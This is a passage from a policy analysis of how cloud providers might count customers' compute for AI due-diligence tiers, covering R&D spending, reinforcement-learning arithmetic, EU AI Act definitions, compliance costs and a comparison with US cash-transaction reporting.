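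R&D covers much more than training released models. It also includes experiments at various scales, generating data, and training models that are never released. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much went to final training runs, meaning all pre-training and later training of released models. They took R&D spending for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the companies' Hong Kong stock market listing documents. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they converted the FLOP for each released model to chip-hours using an assumed utilisation, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

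| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent | about $27 million |

The shares are rough estimates, and MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent. Still, all three companies spent most of their R&D money on something other than the final runs.

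MiniMax is the most useful of the three for cloud due diligence because it rented all of its R&D compute. At Denain and Wu's prices, $141 million buys between 47 million and 94 million accelerator-hours, at least 20 times what the start-up rents. Final runs account for 11 million to 21 million of those hours. Whether the remaining hours count toward a tier depends on how the rule treats experiments.

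Many experiments train small models, so they count under a definition that covers any change to a model's weights. But they can go uncounted if a rule applies to each model separately. A hundred experiments of 10^22 operations each total 10^24, but none would reach even the 10^23 limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of existing models.

For a customer tier, it makes more sense to include experiments. Developers use them to find out how to build the next model, and Denain and Wu note that a competitor who learns this from the leading companies could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. Two companies might therefore spend the same on final training runs while only one of them does the research that advances capabilities.

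None of this would change Anthropic's or OpenAI's tier. The $480 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024 is more than 100 times the start-up's $3.9 million bill, so even the narrowest count would put OpenAI in the top tier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half. The choice of what to count matters for customers closer to the thresholds, such as the four with 1,000 chips each.

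### What the spending figures leave out

None of the figures above separate reinforcement learning from pre-training. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 showed the two taking roughly equal amounts of compute. A developer can therefore use far more compute for later training than the 1 per cent that was usual when Heim and Koessler wrote, but one company's chart for one model doesn't show what a typical customer does.

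The figures are also a poor guide to the rest of the market. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The consultancy Futurum estimates that, across the market, spending on inference matched spending on training in 2024 and exceeded it in 2025. Its latest figures put training at 41.4 per cent of spending on what it calls AI platforms infrastructure. That category includes managed services, so the figures don't directly measure how rented chips are used.

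Spending is also an unreliable guide to how much computing a company did, because prices vary with the contract. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments. According to Anthropic's filing, these cost significantly more than comparable long-term ones. If Anthropic used the short-term compute mainly to serve customers, inference would make up a larger share of its compute spending than of its chip-hours.

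Different measures of compute can give very different comparisons of the same two companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 at about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. At the end of the year, Anthropic had about three-quarters as much capacity measured by electrical power, and about 68 per cent as much measured by H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Some of the gap between the spending and capacity figures may come from Anthropic adding capacity late in the year, and some from its use of cheaper chips designed by Google and Amazon. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's peak speed, but a count of accelerator-hours would treat the two chips as equal.

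Hosted models further complicate counts based on bills. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services, and Anthropic pays for the chips that run it. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI received a share of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. An all-use count based on bills would therefore have included hosted work in Anthropic's total but not in OpenAI's, although the chips did the same kind of work. Epoch AI estimates that hosted work used about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

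### How reinforcement learning uses the chips

A provider can't label reinforcement learning as purely training or purely inference, because each cycle of it contains both. The laboratory's chips repeat these steps:

1. Copies of the current model attempt a batch of problems, writing out their reasoning and answers one token at a time. The weights don't change, so the chips are doing the same work as the chatbot company's.
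2. A program scores each rollout, for example by running the computer code it contains. If another model does the scoring, this step is more inference.
3. The software runs the rollouts back through the model and calculates how to change each weight so that high-scoring rollouts become more likely. Then it changes the weights.
4. The software copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

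In a simple case, the laboratory generates each token once and trains on it once, and scoring takes almost no compute. If the forward pass that produces a token takes 1 unit of FLOP, the update, which is a full training step, takes about 3 units by Rahman and Tajdari's estimate. Rollouts therefore account for about 25 per cent of the operations.

Their share of the time is much larger because generating text uses the chip less efficiently. To produce one token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units spend much of the time waiting for them. During an update, the chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it does far more arithmetic each time it reads the weights.

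Suppose that generation runs at 8 per cent of peak speed and the update at 40 per cent. Both speeds are assumptions. The time each step takes is its FLOP divided by its speed:

rollouts: 1 ÷ 0.08 = 12.5

update: 3 ÷ 0.40 = 7.5

Rollouts now take 12.5 of the 20 units of time, or about 62 per cent of the accelerator-hours. The whole job runs at 20 per cent of peak speed, because it performs 4 units of FLOP in the time the chips could have performed 20.

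Denain and Wu assume speeds of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, so 40 per cent for the update is probably optimistic. For reinforcement learning as a whole, they assume 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The cases below all fall between 1 and 20 per cent.

| Speed of generation | Speed of update | Speed of whole job | Rollouts' share of operations | Rollouts' share of hours |
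|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 40 per cent | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 8 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent | 25 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 3 per cent | 25 per cent | 9 per cent | 25 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 25 per cent | 4 per cent | 25 per cent | 89 per cent |

Rollouts still take 25 per cent of operations because that share depends only on the ratio of tokens generated to tokens trained on. That ratio can also change. If the laboratory generates four rollouts for every one it trains on, rollouts take 4 units out of 7, or 57 per cent of operations. At the original speeds of 8 and 40 per cent, they take 87 per cent of the hours. If the laboratory instead trains on every rollout twice, rollouts take 14 per cent of operations and, at the same speeds, 45 per cent of the hours.

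### What the provider would count

The laboratory rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days. If generation runs at 8 per cent of peak and updates run at 40 per cent, the provider could record any of these totals for the laboratory.

| What the provider counts | Total |
|---|---|
| All billed time | 2.16 million accelerator-hours |
| Time spent on updates | 810,000 accelerator-hours |
| Compute budget at peak speed | 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
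| Operations performed, including rollouts | about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Operations performed in updates | about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the provider measures operations, leaving out rollouts reduces the laboratory's total by a quarter, so it hardly matters whether rollouts count as training. If the provider measures hours, leaving them out reduces the total by well over half. With a threshold of 1 million accelerator-hours, the laboratory would face closer checks only if rollouts counted.

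The unit would also matter in the earlier weighted scheme, which gave training a weight of 1 and rollouts 0.5. That example assumed rollouts took 80 per cent of the laboratory's hours. If they took 62.5 per cent instead, the weighted total would rise from about 1.3 million hours to 1.485 million, only 15,000 short of the tier with continuous monitoring, so the laboratory could change its tier just by adjusting how it generates text.

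Customers could easily get around a rule that counted only update hours, even by accident. If the laboratory generated four rollouts for every one it used, its update time would drop to about 280,000 hours. It would still be renting the same chips to improve the same model, and could well improve it more by learning only from the best attempts.

Measuring operations avoids this problem, but the provider would need utilisation readings from the chips as well as its billing records. If it assumed Heim and colleagues' 34 per cent utilisation instead, it would estimate 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about 70 per cent too many, and a customer doing reinforcement learning would look like a bigger trainer than it is.

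### Renting the two halves separately

Developers can run the two halves of the cycle on different machines. At these speeds, the laboratory could give 625 chips to generation and 375 to updates, and the two groups would keep pace with each other. It could also rent each group from a different company.

The machines that generate rollouts don't need the fast network that pre-training needs. Rollouts are mostly text, so sending them to the training machines takes little bandwidth. Sending back the new weights takes more. A model with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in about 16 seconds. An ordinary link between data centres could be fast enough for that, provided the laboratory didn't update the model every few seconds.

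The company renting out the 625 chips would see only inference, and the laboratory could truthfully declare that those chips never update a model's weights. A classifier might well label the work inference too, and the 2026 experiments give little evidence that it would do otherwise. Rahman and Tajdari's 867 training runs consist of supervised training, two kinds of multi-chip training, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and disguised training, with no category listed for reinforcement learning.

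Incoming traffic might reveal more than power use does. During reinforcement learning, the machines generating outputs would receive a file the size of the model repeatedly, perhaps every few minutes, whereas a chatbot company replaces its model every few months. A provider that already meters incoming traffic could notice this, though the lab could make it less obvious by sending only the changes to the weights. A simpler approach would be to require customers that declare inference to say whether they use the outputs to train a model, on that provider's machines or anywhere else.

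### Synthetic data and the European definition

Rollouts are one kind of synthetic data, training data that a model produced. A developer can also have a strong model write textbook explanations or worked solutions and use them to pre-train another model. The arithmetic is the same as for reinforcement learning if the developer uses each token once. If it reuses the data for several models, the compute used to generate the data is divided among them and becomes a smaller share of each model's total.

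The EU AI Act's total includes the computation used to generate synthetic data because Recital 111 covers activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, whether or not they change the weights. Rollouts fit that description, so the laboratory's total under the Act would be the full 1.5 × 10^24 operations, whichever chips it used for each half of the cycle.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models give developers two ways to estimate total compute. Developers can multiply the number of chips by time, peak speed and average utilisation, which is the compute-budget formula with a realistic figure for utilisation. They can also calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the amount of data it processed.

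Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model also takes on a model provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. Suppose the laboratory started from a model that took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which puts the threshold at about 1.3 × 10^24. The laboratory exceeds the threshold if its rollouts count and stays under it if they don't, so the classification of rollouts matters here even though the unit is FLOP.

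A purpose test suits developers, who know why they ran each job. It's harder for a cloud provider to apply, because the purpose of a job can change after it has run. The chatbot company might answer a million questions in March and decide in June to fine-tune its model on the best answers. To count that work as training, the provider would have to reclassify hours it billed three months earlier, when the work was ordinary inference. A workable cloud rule would probably ignore such cases, or ask customers to declare generation only if they planned from the start to train on the output.

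A different company may also have generated the data. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic paid for the inference that produced those answers, so MiniMax's cloud bill would include only the computing it did with them afterward.

Counting that compute toward MiniMax's total wouldn't change much. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, which is a guess, the whole set would be 26 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that developers use for pre-training. The answers were valuable because of the model that generated them. The compute used to generate data is almost no guide to its quality, so it would be better to catch distillation by watching the accounts that collect the answers, which is the job of the company selling access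 to the model.

### Does a large inference bill signal danger?

Whether inference should count also depends on whether a customer that does more of it is more dangerous. Its total is roughly a product of three things:

inference compute = number of answers × tokens per answer × FLOP per token

Using more tokens per answer can make a model more capable. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a developer can also have it make many attempts and keep the best. Generating more answers at once means running more copies of the model.

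Both give a government some reason to care about volume. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if developers get better results mainly by using more compute at deployment, rules based on training compute will lose much of their force. Running a strong model well would also be expensive, so anyone who stole its weights would need a lot of hardware to use it fully, and the first models to match human workers could run only in small numbers. On that view, a customer's inference capacity limits what it can do, much as its compute budget limits what it can train.

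The limit is loose, though, because it depends on the model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents (copies of a model, each working through a task on its own) at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. A provider that knew only how much hardware a customer had could misjudge the number of agents by a factor of ten or more.

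The usual units also measure inference poorly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. A given peak speed could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. A threshold in TPP, such as the one in BIS's November rule, would have to fall by more than 40 per cent a year to keep representing the same number of agents. A threshold in accelerator-hours has the same weakness.

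A more basic objection is that most inference appears to be ordinary commercial use, and a large inference bill most likely comes from a popular product. OpenAI serves around a billion people. It had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute that year for inference, so very roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents served those users, or one for every 1,150 people. At that ratio, the chatbot company's 1,000 chips would serve a little over a million people.

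Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A fixed limit on inference would catch more companies every year simply because people used their products more.

Tiers based on volume would also miss a criminal group like the one described earlier. If it rented a single server with eight H100s for 90 days to run a powerful model with published weights, it would use 17,280 accelerator-hours, less than 1 per cent of the chatbot company's total, and pay about $31,000 at $1.80 an hour. If the server generates 1,000 tokens a second, which is again an assumption, it would produce about 7.8 billion tokens, enough for the group to use 10 million reasoning tokens on each of nearly 800 hard problems. More reasoning may make a model more capable, but one user can do a lot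 of it without renting much hardware.

The case for counting inference depends on the type of harm. A volume threshold would do very little to stop someone from obtaining a weapon design, which they need to do only once. It makes more sense for harms that need many copies of a model working in parallel, such as attacking thousands of computer networks in the same week or flooding social media with tailored propaganda. It also makes sense if a company could use large numbers of agents to do AI research, one of the situations where Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control inference. Nobody seems to have compared cloud customers' inference volume with the harm their models caused, so for now the case rests on reasoning like this.

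A stronger reason to count inference is that a company renting machines directly can switch them to training overnight. The developer may not have that control when a cloud company hosts the model and runs the machines itself, a point Epoch AI makes about the services that sell access to Claude and OpenAI's models. A provider that counts inference because the machines could be used for training could therefore leave out capacity that the customer can't redirect, even if the customer pays for it.

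If a large inference customer does control its chips, the provider could learn more by asking which model the customer runs and who directs the copies than by finding the exact number of hours. The model matters because a small translation model and a frontier agent can fill the same chips. The chatbot company's million users each want something different, and few of them control more than one conversation at a time. If a company with the same 1,000 chips ran thousands of agents on a single project of its own, it would direct all of that capacity with one set of instructions. The provider could partly check who directs the copies by looking at outside traffic, which should be heavy for a public chatbot and might be light for a private fleet of agents.

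## Who is swept in when everything counts

A provider that counts all accelerator use will probably spend most of its effort on customers doing ordinary work, some of whom won't be using AI at all. Nobody has run such a scheme, so any estimate of the burden depends on assumptions. As a partial precedent, American banks have reported large cash transactions for more than fifty years, whatever the money was for.

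### Who rents chips in bulk

The weighted scheme described earlier had a filter of 500,000 accelerator-hours in 90 days, which a customer reaches by running about 232 chips around the clock.

Companies that only serve models would reach the threshold quickly. At OpenAI's rough ratio of one H100-equivalent for every 1,150 people, 232 H100-equivalents serve about 267,000 users, which isn't many for a consumer app. Other companies have no public users but run models over large archives, for example to transcribe recorded calls or translate manuals.

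Cloud providers don't seem to publish the size of their non-AI customers' jobs, so the table gives made-up examples that would be big enough to reach the filter.

| Customer | Job over 90 days | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | 1,000 chips for two hours, four times a day | 720,000 |
| Drug company | Simulating how 12,500 candidate molecules bind to a protein, at 40 hours each | 500,000 |
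| Film studio | Rendering 144,000 frames (100 minutes of film), at 3.5 hours each | 504,000 |
| Bank | Estimating trading losses on 1,000 chips for eight hours a night, on 63 trading days | 504,000 |

Some of these customers are less likely than others to rent H100s. Many national weather services have their own supercomputers. A film studio would probably prefer a graphics chip, because the H100 lacks the circuits that speed up ray tracing. Cryptocurrency miners should be rare, because Ethereum, the main currency people mined on graphics chips, ended mining in 2022, and Bitcoin miners use chips that can only mine. A miner on a rented H100 is quite likely to be using somebody else's account or credit card, so the provider has a reason to investigate under any counting rule.

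The bank's total applies only if it pays just for the hours it uses. If it reserves the chips to guarantee access every night, the provider bills it for 2.16 million hours, the same as the start-up, although the chips are idle most of that time.

No provider, government or research group appears to have published the share of rented accelerators that do non-AI work. Futurum's estimates cover AI infrastructure and Epoch AI's cover AI compute, so neither gives this share. It is probably small for chips like the H100, since customers whose simulations can't use the tensor cores pay for a lot of speed they don't get. But even with a small share of hours, non-AI users could be a large share of customers, because a few AI companies rent so many chips each.

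### A thousand large customers

A hypothetical provider has 1,000 customers above the filter. Twenty are training big models, 700 only serve models and 280 do no AI work. Sixteen of the 20 declare their training, and the other four pretend to be serving models or running simulations. For simplicity, no customer fine-tunes models or does reinforcement learning.

The provider can make two kinds of check. In an ownership check, it finds out who the customer is and who controls it. In a work review, a specialist looks at the customer's declaration, the readings from its chips and its answers to questions.

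The provider may also use a classifier to choose whose work to review. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of non-training work as training, and some disguises cut its accuracy to less than half. If the provider's version flags 3 per cent of the 980 customers who aren't training, or about 30, and catches two of the four who hide their training, the provider will review about 48 customers, including the 16 who declare it.

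| Counting rule | Ownership checks | Work reviews | Trainers who get neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-only, relying on declarations | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Training-only, with the classifier | 48 | 48 | 2 |
| Two-step | 1,000 | 48 | 0 |
| All-use | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Under two-step counting, the provider still doesn't review the work of two hidden trainers, but it knows who owns them. Knowing the owner is useful if a customer is a front for a sanctioned company, because the provider can turn it away. It is much less useful if a well-known company with nothing odd in its ownership is secretly training a model.

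The number of trainers who hide has the largest effect on how many the provider misses. The next table varies only that number and covers training-only counting, because a provider that counts all use gives everyone at least an ownership check.

| Trainers who hide, out of 20 | Missed, relying on declarations | Missed, with the classifier | Work reviews, with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
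| 4 | 4 | 2 | 48 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

If everybody is honest, the provider finds all 20 big trainers by asking, and the other 980 ownership checks add nothing to the search. If half of the trainers hide, asking finds only half. The amount of work hardly changes from row to row, so a provider couldn't tell from its caseload which row applied. The case for all-use counting depends heavily on how often cloud customers lie about their work, which nobody has measured.

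The false-alarm rate matters more for honest customers. It is still unknown for large simulations, so suppose the classifier flags 30 per cent of the 280 non-AI customers. That adds 84 false alarms to the 21 among companies that serve models, bringing the total number of customers the provider reviews to 123. Climate institutes and drug companies would face many more reviews, but the total would still be only about an eighth of that under all-use counting.

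### What a check costs

There is little direct evidence on cost. When the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in 2024, it acknowledged that they would "impose compliance costs for at least some U.S. IaaS providers", as quoted by the trade news site MeriTalk. Even exact figures for identity checks would be a poor guide to the cost of reviewing a large customer's work.

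An ownership check should be fairly cheap for a company of this size. Egan and Heim suggest that providers collect proof of incorporation, a tax number, lists of directors, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality and home address. They note that companies already have most of this ready for their banks. If the provider and the customer each spend 10 hours on the check, at $100 an hour, it costs $2,000. A work review takes longer, say 100 hours for the provider and 50 for the customer, and would cost $15,000 at the same rate.

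At those prices, the 1,000 customers and their provider would together spend $17 million under all-use counting, about $2.7 million under two-step counting, and about $800,000 under training-only counting with the classifier. These totals exclude the cost of building the classifier. Two-step counting costs $1.9 million more than training-only counting because it requires ownership checks on 952 more customers, two of whom are hiding a training run.

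Each of these customers pays at least $900,000 to rent its chips, assuming $1.80 per chip-hour. An ownership check adds at most 0.2 per cent to that, and a full check adds at most 1.9 per cent. Both figures could be much too low, because banks have found financial checks expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, although that covers far more than checking customers.

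Smaller providers have less room for mistakes. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and cloud companies, objected that the Commerce proposal didn't adequately explain what a "risk-based" identification programme had to include. It also argued that the definition of a provider didn't account for which companies can get information about customers. A small company that doesn't know how much checking is enough may pay for more than it needs, or stop selling to large customers.

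Delay could cost the provider more than the paperwork. If it holds 1,000 H100s idle for a week while it checks a customer, it loses about $300,000 in rent. It can avoid most of this loss by checking reserved customers between signing the contract and handing over the machines, and on-demand customers before they reach the filter. That doesn't help a forecaster who suddenly needs a thousand chips because a hurricane is approaching, so the provider would have to let such a customer start and do the checks afterward.

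Privacy matters more in a work review than in an ownership check. A drug company may not want anyone to know which protein it is studying, and its cloud provider may be a competitor. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google Cloud and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Ownership checks carry a privacy risk too, because the provider holds the home addresses of many people who have nothing to do with AI, and a thief could steal them.

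Some customers would go elsewhere. A German climate institute could rent from a European company that didn't make these checks, and so could a developer with something to hide. Egan and Heim expect that requirements with a serious effect on privacy would provoke a backlash from industry and weaken its position. They argue against banning Chinese customers from American clouds on similar grounds, because a ban could push those customers to other suppliers and leave the United States with no record of what they use. A review that exposed their research might lead many companies to move their work abroad, though a 0.2 per cent cost seems unlikely to.

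The demand on reviewers' attention is the hardest burden to price. Egan and Heim say that a threshold low enough to cover all AI models would produce too much information to be useful. Suppose the provider has ten specialists, each with 500 hours a quarter for work reviews. Under two-step counting, they can spend about 104 hours on each of the 48 cases. Under all-use counting, they can spend only five hours on each of 1,000 cases, and giving every case the full 100 hours would take 200 specialists.

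The zero in the last row of the first table may therefore be misleading. A reviewer with five hours will read the declaration of a company that claims to serve a chatbot, see that it resembles the previous forty, and approve it. If reviewers approve two of the four hidden trainers this way, the provider will have missed as many as under two-step counting and spent about as much time on reviews, and 952 more customers will have had to explain their work.

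### Fifty years of cash reports

American banks, casinos and money-transfer businesses must report to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. Like a compute count that includes every workload, the rule covers honest and criminal business alike.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that institutions filed about 167 million currency transaction reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, including 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 20.5 million for fiscal 2024. Banks and others also filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports that year, which they submit only when something about a transaction looks wrong.

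Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 per cent of the 167 million cash reports in FinCEN's online portal during those ten years. Several agencies also copy the reports into their own systems. When GAO included those systems in its count for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3 per cent of the decade's reports that year. The most common industries in the reports were food shops, restaurants and petrol stations, and investigators opened those reports less often than average. Such businesses handle a lot of cash in their ordinary work, much as a climate institute uses a lot of compute.

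Investigators still value the reports. In a GAO survey of agencies with direct access to them, an estimated 91 per cent called them important to investigations or prosecutions. Most search them for a suspect's name when they already have a case. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, one of the few agencies that keep count, opened about 35 cases a year that began with a cash report. Institutions were filing about 18 million reports a year at the time, or roughly half a million for each of those cases.

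About 90 per cent of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64 per cent said they could have done so about as efficiently. This is some evidence for sorting customers by what they do. But the cash rule is useful partly because criminals' attempts to avoid it can expose them. When a bank notices a customer splitting a large deposit into small ones, it files a suspicious activity report. Institutions reported more than 900,000 such attempts in each year from 2019 to 2023. A customer that kept its rental just under a compute threshold might be detected in the same way, if someone was monitoring rentals below the threshold.

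The cash rule lets banks stop reporting on government agencies, listed companies and some other businesses, but banks rarely use these exemptions. Large and regional banks told GAO that exempting a customer takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing the reports. To exempt an unlisted business, a bank has to show that no more than half of the business's revenue comes from activities such as selling cars or transmitting money, and a grocer that also sells money transfers is hard to classify. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) had already argued that wider use of exemptions could reduce the number of reports, which was then over 15 million a year and has since risen. A cloud provider would probably exempt a verified climate institute only if that took less work than checking it.

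Official cost estimates have also been disputed. FinCEN's figures imply that a cash report costs $3.40 to file. Three banks and credit unions thought its estimates reasonable, while others estimated $10 to $81, largely because they counted the managers and compliance staff who review each form. If the $2,000 assumed for an ownership check were too low by the same factors, the real cost would be about $6,000 to $48,000.

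The comparison is weaker in other respects. A provider with 1,000 large customers has far fewer than 20 million reports to handle. A grocer generates a new report whenever it banks enough cash, whereas a provider can check a customer's ownership once and update the file when something changes. The cash reports also go to the government after the transaction, and they achieve little beyond deterrence if nobody opens them. A provider can use a due diligence check to refuse a customer before it gets access to any chips, so the check can be useful even if no official sees it.

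Compute is also a better indicator of danger than cash, at least for training. Criminals can move a fortune in small amounts, but nobody can train a frontier model on a handful of chips. A customer below a well-chosen threshold is therefore less able to train a model the government worries about, unless it splits its work among providers. With inference, a small group with one server might do serious harm, so a threshold that counts inference is more like the $10,000 cash-reporting rule.

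### Faster chips and fixed thresholds

The Treasury set the threshold for reporting cash transactions at $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculates that adjusting it would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65 per cent. Banks now report many ordinary transactions that would have been too small, in real terms, to report in 1972.

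Faster chips can push more customers over a fixed compute threshold, just as inflation pushed more transactions over the fixed cash threshold. A hospital group that rents 350 accelerators for 90 days at a time, and moves to a newer chip with each contract, could eventually cross the threshold while running the same kind of work.

| Chip | Aggregate TPP | Compute budget at peak speed | Accelerator-hours |
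|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1.7 million | 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 756,000 |
| H100 | 5.5 million | 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 756,000 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 14 million | 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 756,000 |

If a tier started at 12 million TPP, the figure BIS uses for Chinese-owned customers in 15 CFR 744.24, the hospital group would enter it on the third contract without having rented any more chips. The same would happen if a tier started at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

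How much faster chips add to a provider's due diligence work depends on how many customers are just below the threshold. Suppose doubling a threshold halves the number of customers above it, and every customer's chips become 2.5 times as fast with each generation, roughly the step from the H100 to Blackwell. A fixed FLOP threshold that covered 1,000 customers would then cover 2,500 after one generation and 6,250 after two. If about 20 of them were training frontier models throughout, their share would fall from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

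A threshold in accelerator-hours has the opposite problem. The hospital group's total stays the same, but newer chips do more computation per hour. At peak speed, 500,000 hours amount to 5.6 × 10^23 operations on A100s and 4.5 × 10^24 on Blackwell chips, which is more than the estimated total for DeepSeek-V3. Over time, the provider would miss customers it used to check.

The obvious reply is to adjust the threshold. Egan and Heim want government and industry to review it regularly, raising it if society gets better at managing the risks and lowering it if algorithms become more efficient. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is static. The AI Act allows updates but has no formula for them, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

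The cash rule shows how slowly reviews can go. FinCEN considered the threshold in 2004 and 2019 and left it unchanged both times. Congress then told the Treasury to finish a review by January 2022, but it still hadn't done so in July 2024. Most of the agencies that use the reports wanted to keep the threshold where it was, and an estimated 76 per cent thought that raising it would make it harder to fight crime. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might also take into account how long a bank has known its customer. A cloud provider could likewise ask less of a forecaster that it has served for ten years, although a long-standing customer could still start training a model.

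A regulator could avoid some of this with a formula that automatically raises the FLOP threshold each year in line with the speed of the chips that clouds rent out. From the A100 in 2020 to Blackwell in 2024, the threshold would have risen by a factor of about 1.7 a year. But if better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that needed exactly the threshold amount one year would need only a fifth of the new threshold the next. The formula would spare the hospital group, but it would also let through developers of more capable models.

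Keeping the basic check light is therefore the better option, because the provider can then leave the first filter low and accept that it will cover more customers. With 6,250 customers above the filter, ownership checks at $2,000 each would cost $12.5 million, compared with about $106 million for full checks.

Light checks can become heavier, though. The cash report now has 57 fields. FinCEN added some of them, including the customer's gender and industry code, when it moved to electronic filing, saying investigators would find them useful. GAO's survey suggests that about 60 per cent of agencies rarely or never use the gender field, and about 75 per cent rarely or never use the industry code. Both fields are optional, but FinCEN expects banks to fill them in if they know the answer, and several banks told GAO that collecting such details was a burden. A cloud rule could guard against this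 by listing the permitted questions and dropping any that nobody used.
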